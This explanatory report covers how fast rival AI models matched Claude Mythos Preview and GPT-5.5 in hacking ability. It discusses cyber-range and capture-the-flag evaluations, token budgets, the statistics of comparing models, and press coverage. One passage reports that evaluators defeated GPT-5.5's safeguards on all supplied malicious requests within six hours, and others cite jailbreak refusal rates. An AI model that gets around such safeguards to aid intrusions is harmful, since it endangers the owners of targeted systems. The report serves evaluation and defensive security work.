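# How quickly rival AI models match a new model's hacking ability, and why some advances go unnoticed

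## How hacking ability is measured and what counts as catching up

An AI model's hacking ability is its capacity to find and exploit weaknesses in software and computer networks with little or no human help. Security teams use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and intruders can use it to break into other people's. In April 2026, two American developers introduced models that raised this ability sharply, Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counted these advances among the largest jumps it had observed since it began testing.

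Other developers work towards the same level of hacking ability, and AISI describes the time they take as preparation time for defenders. Organisations with access to the strongest models can use it to fix their systems before similar ability becomes available without the same safeguards.

The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and controls access to the model. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model of either kind is a frontier model if its capability is at or near the highest known at a given date.

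Two government bodies supply much of the public evidence. AISI, a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. According to NIST, CAISI is the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and it also compares American systems with those of adversaries. The two bodies sometimes test a model together.

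### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, carrying out an attack

A model can be strong in one part of an attack and weak in another. Vulnerability discovery is finding a security flaw in software, such as by reading source code for a line that would let an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development is turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats the two separately because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both, but the public evidence was much stronger for exploit development.

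Breaking into a company takes more than either skill, because the attacker also has to move from machine to machine, keep track of what has worked and recover from mistakes, often over days. The security-testing company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they must put those tasks in sequence or fix their own errors.

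The oldest and cheapest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a string hidden in a target system. AISI has 96 of these tasks, in four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require about ten years in the field. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the string or doesn't.

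The puzzles are limited because each tests a skill in isolation. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also faulted the format for being unrealistic and representing defensive monitoring poorly, and explained why AISI had moved on to building simulated networks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that the puzzles may also be approaching saturation, the point at which scores are so close to the achievable maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

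Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while ExploitGym contains 898 across V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Both give the model a description of the flaw, so a high score shows that it can exploit a known flaw but gives little evidence that it can find new ones. According to Epoch AI, ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress on a 16-point scale, while ExploitGym counts only complete success. ExploitBench also leaves standard protections on, while ExploitGym turns them off.

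The highest achievable score on such a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws permit the full attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the ceiling. A score of 60% therefore leaves little room for improvement. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code.

The third kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Ranges can show differences between models that puzzles don't distinguish. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new OpenAI model scored 100% on single network-attack challenges, compared with 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. The differences were larger on Irregular's longer scenarios, one of which no OpenAI model had solved before.

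### The Last Ones

AISI's The Last Ones is the range used most often in comparisons from 2026. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database, and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

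AISI usually runs a model ten times and reports the average number of steps it completed and the number of runs in which it reached the end. The average reflects partial progress, which matters because most models have never finished. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April 2026.

The network in The Last Ones is an easier target than most real ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that it has no active defenders, no defensive tooling, and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. A real intruder who triggers an alert may soon lose access. The exercise also starts with the attacker already inside the network, and its designers have arranged the flaws into a chain, so a route to the end always exists. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems"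 once inside.

A poor result is also hard to interpret. When a model stalls at step 11, AISI cannot tell from the step count whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) introduced Zero Energy in December, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

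Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, points out that even this range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The lack of a security team is a serious gap because such a team looks for warning signals, and the models of the day left them when working under defensive pressure in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June evaluation on open ranges. Testers also don't share a standard for "hardened". Irregular, for example, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on its own fully hardened targets.

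### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token budget limits how many tokens a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. Evaluators set a budget to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, its exact size seldom mattered because most models stopped making progress early in an attempt.

That has changed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

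success at budget T ≈ success at budget T₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here b is the gain per doubling. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so b is a little over five percentage points. The extra runs are also inexpensive, as AISI paid around $10 for an average attempt at the 50-million limit.

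On a long cyber range, the token budget can determine whether any model succeeds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could finish one such range, The Last Ones, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen no completions and might have concluded that the models were equally harmless.

Small token budgets also narrow the measured gap between leading models and their followers. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the gap tends to widen as the limit rises. AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for the trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that the resulting figures understate what the models can do.

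The number of attempts also affects the score. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve attempts, while AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% by AISI's method and about 93% by OpenAI's.

### Four dates that "release" can mean

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and another model matching it. Calculating it means choosing one of up to four possible dates for each model.

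Internal completion comes first, when the developer has a finished model that its own staff can use. Outsiders rarely learn this date, though they sometimes get hints. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out its highest level of hacking risk, "Critical", for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Completion is also hard to date exactly, because developers save many checkpoints (versions of a model from different points in its training) and may keep improving a model after outsiders have tested it.

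Under restricted access, a developer lets only chosen organisations use a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. OpenAI did something similar in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that vetted defenders were getting a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after the company had delayed Astra.

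General access begins when any customer can use the model through the developer's service. Developers of open-weight models also release the weights for download, sometimes soon after general access begins. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

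To see how much the choice matters, suppose that models A and B come from different developers, do not change after completion and score the same on every test.

| Date | Model A (closed-weight) | Model B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal completion | 1 January | 1 June |
| Restricted access | 1 March | none |
| General access | 1 June | 1 July |
| Downloadable weights | never | 1 August |

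B trails A by one month when measured by general access and by five months when measured by internal completion, which is the better guide to how far apart the two research teams are. A defender who received A on 1 March has five months to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model without supervision. A's developer has seven months, counting from the day it finished the model. If the developer had delayed general access until 1 September, B would have been two months ahead when measured by general access, even though neither model would have changed.

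Published estimates of how long rivals take to catch up mostly rely on public release dates. CAISI compared publicly released models when it estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI also measures from one release date to another. Neither method accounts for models that developers haven't released.

The lag also depends on which ability is tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, matched a December 2025 model in overall capability and a February 2026 model in hacking. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

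### Near-parity and unequal risk

Two models are at near-parity when they perform so similarly that the available tests show only a small difference or cannot reliably rank them. This depends on the tests as well as the models, because a large difference in ability may not appear in the scores on a saturated test.

Small samples make the ranking even less certain. A model that finishes a range in three of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a rival that finishes six of ten, the interval is roughly 26% to 88%. The second model may well be better, but evaluators can't tell from completions alone and have to look at the average number of steps or at other tests.

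Models with equal scores can still pose very different risks. AISI switches off hacking safeguards in many of its tests to measure the most a model can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cautions that comparisons with closed-weight models based on such tests do not describe those models as customers normally use them. Safeguards also vary in strength. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to talk models past their hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

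The developer of a closed-weight model can also monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers permanently give up these options when they release a model's weights, because copies run on private machines and users can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. AISI compared Anthropic's closed-weight Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so one attempt with Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 45 with V4 Pro.

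## GPT-5.5: a rival sixteen days after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. In AISI's first tests, the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, six more than the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

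OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, on 23 April, and to software developers a day later. AISI published a comparison on 30 April and judged that GPT-5.5 had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's. In *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5 was generally available and Mythos Preview was not. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that defeated them on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

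The sixteen-day gap is much shorter than the six to 18 months Anthropic had expected rivals to need, but it doesn't measure how long OpenAI took to catch up. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, wrote on launch day that the security-testing company XBOW had been trying the model for a couple of weeks, so a working version existed no more than a few days after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI could hardly have built it in response. The two companies had been working towards the same level in parallel and announced their results in the same month, though OpenAI was first to make its model generally available.

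### The April comparison

AISI's suite had 95 tasks at the time. The expert tasks include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking encryption and writing exploits for memory flaws. One requires the model to build a tool that decodes a compiled program. According to Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, GPT-5.5 solved that task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, for $1.73 in usage fees.

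GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%, and Anthropic's generally available Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, and both averaged about 22 steps. Neither model finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Both got stuck on the ordinary computer systems an attacker must cross before reaching the industrial ones.

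AISI put the margins of error at ±8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and ±8.7 for Mythos Preview, so a difference of 2.8 points means little. AISI attempts each task five times, and all four percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks, so GPT-5.5 probably succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

The margins are probably single standard errors, because AISI's margins in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) are about twice as wide for similar scores. If so, and if the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 26 points in GPT-5.5's. The true interval is probably narrower, because both models faced the same tasks and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

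The same arithmetic weakens the claim, which few people questioned, that GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4. Its 19-point lead is only about one and a half standard errors, so on the expert tasks alone, the improvement would be likely but unproven.

### Why the published figures moved

Anyone who looks up these results will find several versions of them.

| Publication | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones |
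|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April | 73% | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| OpenAI's system card, 23 April | – | 66.7% | – | 1 of 10 |
| AISI's comparison, 30 April | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI on task length, May | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview explains one of the changes. AISI received it after its first tests, and that version finished six of ten attempts.

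GPT-5.5's figures rose twice. The system card's figures come from tests before launch, for which OpenAI gave AISI one checkpoint representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. AISI may have tested a later version for its own comparison, or made more attempts. It did not explain the third completion in its May post. Chance could account for both increases, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would finish one, two or three of ten runs about 77% of the time.

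It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score fell from 73% to 68.6%. New attempts, revised tasks or stricter marking could each have caused the drop. If there were 21 tasks, the drop amounts to five attempts out of 105, as does GPT-5.5's rise from 66.7% to 71.4%. These small changes turned Mythos Preview's six-point lead in the first published scores into a three-point lead for GPT-5.5 a week later.

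The Ars Technica report on Slashdot gives GPT-5.5 three completions and Mythos Preview two, which looks like a plain mistake. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both give GPT-5.5 two, and AISI's own first post gives Mythos Preview three.

### Three completions against two

Mythos Preview's three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's two completions comes from the same calculation. Its upper limit is the rate p at which a model would finish two runs or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

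(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025

The upper limit is about 56%. The lower limit, about 3%, is the rate at which a model would finish two or more runs only 2.5% of the time. The two models' intervals mostly overlap, so these runs are not enough to rank the models. The five completions were split three and two, which is as close to a tie as five allows.

This does not show that the models were equal. Suppose one model's true success rate on the range is 20% and another's is 50%, a difference that would matter to anyone defending a network. If an evaluator runs each model ten times and applies a standard significance test (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level), the test will detect the difference in only about 13% of such experiments. In the rest, the evaluator will report no significant difference, which is also the likely result when the models are equal.

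To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, an evaluator first decides the largest difference that would not matter, then runs enough attempts to rule out anything larger. If both models finish about a quarter of their runs, estimating the difference to within ten percentage points either way takes roughly 145 runs of each. AISI puts the list price of one full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 145 runs would cost around $12,000.

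In June, Epoch AI used newer benchmarks that were not yet saturated and judged the version of Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners to be much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development. "Near-parity" is still a fair description of the April results, because the average number of steps and the expert tasks also showed no clear gap.

### What other testers found

Irregular ran GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and solved seven of the 11 scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9% and solved five. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers are comparable. These results support near-parity between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a second set of long attacks. They aren't fully independent of AISI's results, because Irregular also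 helped AISI build its advanced tasks.

The American testers at CAISI were less impressed. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and a test of vulnerability discovery, but when CAISI's security experts worked with it directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model two versions older. This could be consistent with the other agency's findings, because a model that finishes more long tasks alone may not seem much better to an expert who is guiding it. CAISI's published summary is too short to settle the question.

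OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 passed 14 of its 15 in-house cyber ranges, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. The pass rule is generous, since the model needs only one success in 16 attempts. In a harder test, OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, in some cases for days. GPT-5.5 found credible leads but never produced a complete working attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads to pursue. On this evidence, OpenAI rated the model's hacking risk "High" rather than "Critical".

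XBOW's tests are closer to commercial security work. The company runs its AI agents on vulnerable versions of open-source applications and measures the share of known flaws they miss. GPT-5 missed 40%, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it. When XBOW supplied the code, the scores were so high that Ziegler considered that half of the benchmark no longer useful.

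These results deserve some caution. XBOW had early access to GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and sells automated security testing that runs on models like it, so favorable results also help promote XBOW's product. The flaws were already public, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training. The miss rate also ignores false alarms. Although Ziegler's headline referred to "Mythos-like hacking", the post includes no test of Mythos Preview. It supports the claim that GPT-5.5 was a large improvement on earlier models, but the comparison with Anthropic's model relies on what others had said.

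### General ability or training for cyber work

Based on this comparison, AISI suggested in a passage quoted by Slashdot that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was "a byproduct of more general improvements in long-horizon autonomy, reasoning, and coding" rather than a breakthrough specific to one model. The obvious alternative explanation is that both companies had trained their models for security work, for example by rewarding them for solving hacking tasks.

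If AISI is right, any sufficiently good programming agent will also be capable at hacking, whether or not its developer wants that. If the skill instead depends on special training, companies can leave that training out, and some strong general models will remain weak at hacking.

GPT-5.5's other results fit AISI's explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a rise from 75.1% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests long command-line tasks, and from 27.1% to 35.4% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI attributed the gains on its cyber ranges to persistence, which is useful in almost any long task. XBOW's agents often have to decide whether to keep trying or give up, and it found that GPT-5.5 persisted too long half as often as earlier GPT models.

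General gains can also look sudden on a test that counts only complete success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model gets one independent try at each. Its chance of finishing is its success rate per step raised to the 32nd power, which is about 3% at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 38% at 97%. Real models can retry and real steps are not independent, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that sometimes does. This effect may explain why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, denies there was a sudden jump in capability, while AISI counts the two models among the largest jumps it has seen.

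Some evidence fits AISI's explanation less well. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Yet Opus 4.7 was more than 20 points behind GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert tasks. GPT-5.5 also gained less than one point over GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, while its success rate on CyScenarioBench nearly tripled. Coding ability is therefore too broad an explanation. Terminal-Bench, where GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 13 points, matches the hacking results better, perhaps because attacking a network is itself long command-line work.

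Trends over time are also ambiguous. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for ordinary software tasks. We would expect similar rates if a common cause drove both. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above the security trend, while adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only to 4.0 months. One additional model can't move a fitted trend far, so the contrast is at most a hint that security skills improved more than programming in April.

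Neither company has published enough about its training to settle the matter. OpenAI's system card mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, but does not list the tasks. OpenAI also offered defenders a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but described it as "cyber-permissive", which suggests that it refuses fewer requests, not necessarily that it is more skilled.

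A third developer, xAI, provides a better test because it disclosed more about its training than OpenAI did. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists office work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and the tuning of low-level code as areas covered by reinforcement learning. The list does not include security, though it may be incomplete. The model still scored close to its rivals on a test of reproducing known software flaws, and xAI expects strong programming ability to bring hacking ability with it.

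General improvement, especially in long command-line work, probably explains most of what happened in April. Security training may also have contributed, but the evidence that it was necessary is much weaker.

### How far parity extended: Google, Meta and xAI

In April, only Anthropic and OpenAI were near parity. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had both scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, according to the developers' own safety reports, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Epoch AI collected these results in June 2026, and Google and Meta have released newer models than the ones tested. A model that scored 0% may still have had relevant skills, because the benchmark counts only runs that complete a whole scenario. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model until GPT-5.5 replaced it, scored 9%.

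Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stronger. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that it reached the alert threshold for hacking in Google's safety framework, a warning level below the one Google calls critical. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with this model in April, and Gemini was 14 points behind on Terminal-Bench. If hacking depends mainly on long command-line work, Google was behind in the underlying ability too. The alert threshold is Google's own measure, so it doesn't show how Gemini 3.1 Pro compares with Mythos Preview on any of AISI's tests.

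Meta's recent standing is harder to judge. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) lists Muse Spark 1.1 among the models evaluated between January and July, but XBOW concentrated on the strongest models in each price category. Muse Spark 1.1's inclusion therefore shows that it was competitive for its price, but not that Meta had matched GPT-5.5, which is on the same list.

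There is more evidence about xAI, and it points to rapid improvement. LLM Stats' *CyBench* lists the older Grok 4.1 Thinking as solving 39% of Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 100% for Mythos Preview. By July, XBOW was testing Grok 4.5. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* rated it near the frontier in offensive security and called it the strongest choice across the middle of the price range. XBOW has a commercial interest here too, although it uses models from several developers and so has less reason to favour any one of them.

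Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, 16 weeks after GPT-5.5. xAI reports a score of 79.7% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model is given a description of a known flaw and must reproduce the crash it causes. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The leading model in xAI's comparison, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.6%. xAI ran its own model and took the other scores from the developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

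CyberGym is a poor test of whether xAI had caught up with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's April model. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. xAI's model scored 79.7%, about two points below GPT-5.5 and 0.7 points above GPT-5.4, which never finished The Last Ones. That score is compatible with the level of either OpenAI model.

Longer tasks would separate those possibilities, but xAI's card includes only long programming tasks, with no cyber-range result. On SWE-Marathon, where a single task can take hours, Grok 4.6 solved 31.9%, compared with 42.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, it scored 26.0%, compared with 34.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5% for Claude Opus 5. If the April jump came mainly from the ability to sustain long pieces of work, xAI was still clearly behind the two leaders of August. It is uncertain whether xAI had reached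 their April level.

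## Why Mythos Preview drew more attention than GPT-5.5

AISI's April tests could not rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by hacking ability, but reporters treated hacking as the main fact about Anthropic's model and as one feature among many of OpenAI's. Much of this difference in coverage began with the companies' announcements.

### How the companies introduced the models

Anthropic built the launch of Mythos Preview around hacking. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), opens with a plan to secure critical software and a model that finds and exploits flaws in it. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It added that the harm to economies, public safety and national security could be severe if such ability spread to people who would not use it safely.

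Journalists had already seen a similar warning in a draft blog post that leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

On launch day, Anthropic's security researchers also published a technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which called the model "a watershed moment for security". They conceded that outsiders would find some of their claims hard to verify, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and they could not responsibly describe them. Instead they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, so that readers can later confirm that the reports existed in April.

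OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as a tool for office work, programming and research.

| | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.5, 23 April |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle of the launch post | "Securing critical software for the AI era" | "A new class of intelligence for real work" |
| Place of hacking in the post | Opening paragraphs | The last row of the first results table, then a section near the end |
| Company's description of the advance | "a leap in these cyber skills" | "an incremental but important step" |
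| Users at launch | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others | Paying users of ChatGPT and Codex |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125, after free credits | $5 and $30 |

In the hacking row of its results table, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 but left out Mythos Preview. This was reasonable for a sales document, since most customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview. But someone who read only the launch post would not learn how close GPT-5.5 was to the model that had caused such alarm two weeks earlier.

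The system cards, the long safety documents that accompany a release, differ less than the launch posts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has about 245 pages, including seven on hacking and 39 on the model's possible welfare. Its introduction, however, attributes the decision to withhold the model largely to its hacking skills. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

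OpenAI put the hacking results in the ninth chapter of GPT-5.5's system card. It reported AISI's judgement that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall on narrow hacking tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. It also reported the best result on AISI's 32-step range, three completions in ten attempts, without saying that Mythos Preview had achieved it. The evidence that the two models were nearly equal was therefore public on launch day, but only readers who reached that chapter and recognised Mythos Preview's score would have noticed.

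GPT-5.5's risk rating also gave reporters little to write about. It was "High", the same as for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, so the model had not crossed a new threshold. OpenAI was more direct about a later model, GPT-5.6, whose system card lists the advance in hacking first among the six most important things to know.

### Two programmes for defenders

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to participants including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which fixes it could disclose.

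When Anthropic later expanded the programme, it looked for organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI's older programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February, but Willison (2026) admitted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* to missing it. OpenAI refuses fewer security requests from users who prove their identity, for example with a photo of a government-issued document. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing model with fewer restrictions. Willison saw this as OpenAI's response to Mythos and found the announcement hard to follow.

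Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was extending access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, many more participants than Glasswing had at launch. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and AISI for testing.

OpenAI reserved some of GPT-5.5's abilities for verified users. For everyone else, its monitoring system restricted large-scale automated searches for flaws and the chaining of several exploits. OpenAI released a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes this version as a limited preview, open only to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

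Anthropic at first selected organisations whose software mattered most for access, while OpenAI said it did not want to "centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves" and relied more on checking identity. The two programmes have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and began moving Glasswing's members into it.

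### When the comparison reached the press

Mainstream news outlets covered Anthropic's launch within a day. On 8 April, Quartz (2026) reported the $100 million commitment and the company's claim that the model surpassed all but the most skilled human researchers. The same day, Carvão (2026) wrote in a Forbes opinion piece, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, that the release departed from how companies had previously launched proprietary frontier models.

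GPT-5.5 did draw attention. OpenAI briefed reporters on a call and had given nearly 200 partners early access. In the following days, reviewers compared the model with Claude Opus 4.7 on programming, writing, mathematics and price, a natural comparison because customers could choose between the two. GPT-5.5's hacking ability drew less attention, and that attention came later.

Specialists were the first to connect GPT-5.5 with Mythos. On 23 April, Ziegler of XBOW described GPT-5.5 as comparable to Mythos "by all accounts". AISI published its comparison on 30 April, and Willison linked to it the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on social media that day, in a message Neowin later quoted.

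The comparison reached a wider audience on 5 May, twelve days after GPT-5.5's launch, when Axios published *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Two days later, it used the label "Mythos rival" in a headline, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). On 13 May, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted a short notice, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), in which he added that OpenAI's model was generally available.

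These dates show when the comparison appeared, but not how many people read it. Measuring attention properly would require counting articles and searches for each model and separating those about hacking from the rest. The dates still support a narrower claim. Anthropic's model was known for hacking from its first day, while news of GPT-5.5's hacking ability took between one and three weeks to spread beyond people who had tested the model or studied its system card.

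### Explanations for the uneven attention

The companies' own framing is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Anthropic discussed hacking in its opening paragraphs, while OpenAI left it until near the end, and the first news stories gave it similar prominence. The leak, which Anthropic presumably did not want, drew further attention to its version.

Being first also helped. When Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, it still mentioned that Mythos Preview had done so first. The headlines of Ziegler, Axios and Schneier all describe OpenAI's model by comparing it to Anthropic's. Mythos Preview had become the standard of comparison, but we can't tell how much of that was because it came first. If OpenAI had launched first with the same modest announcement, reporters might have missed the advance until Anthropic's launch.

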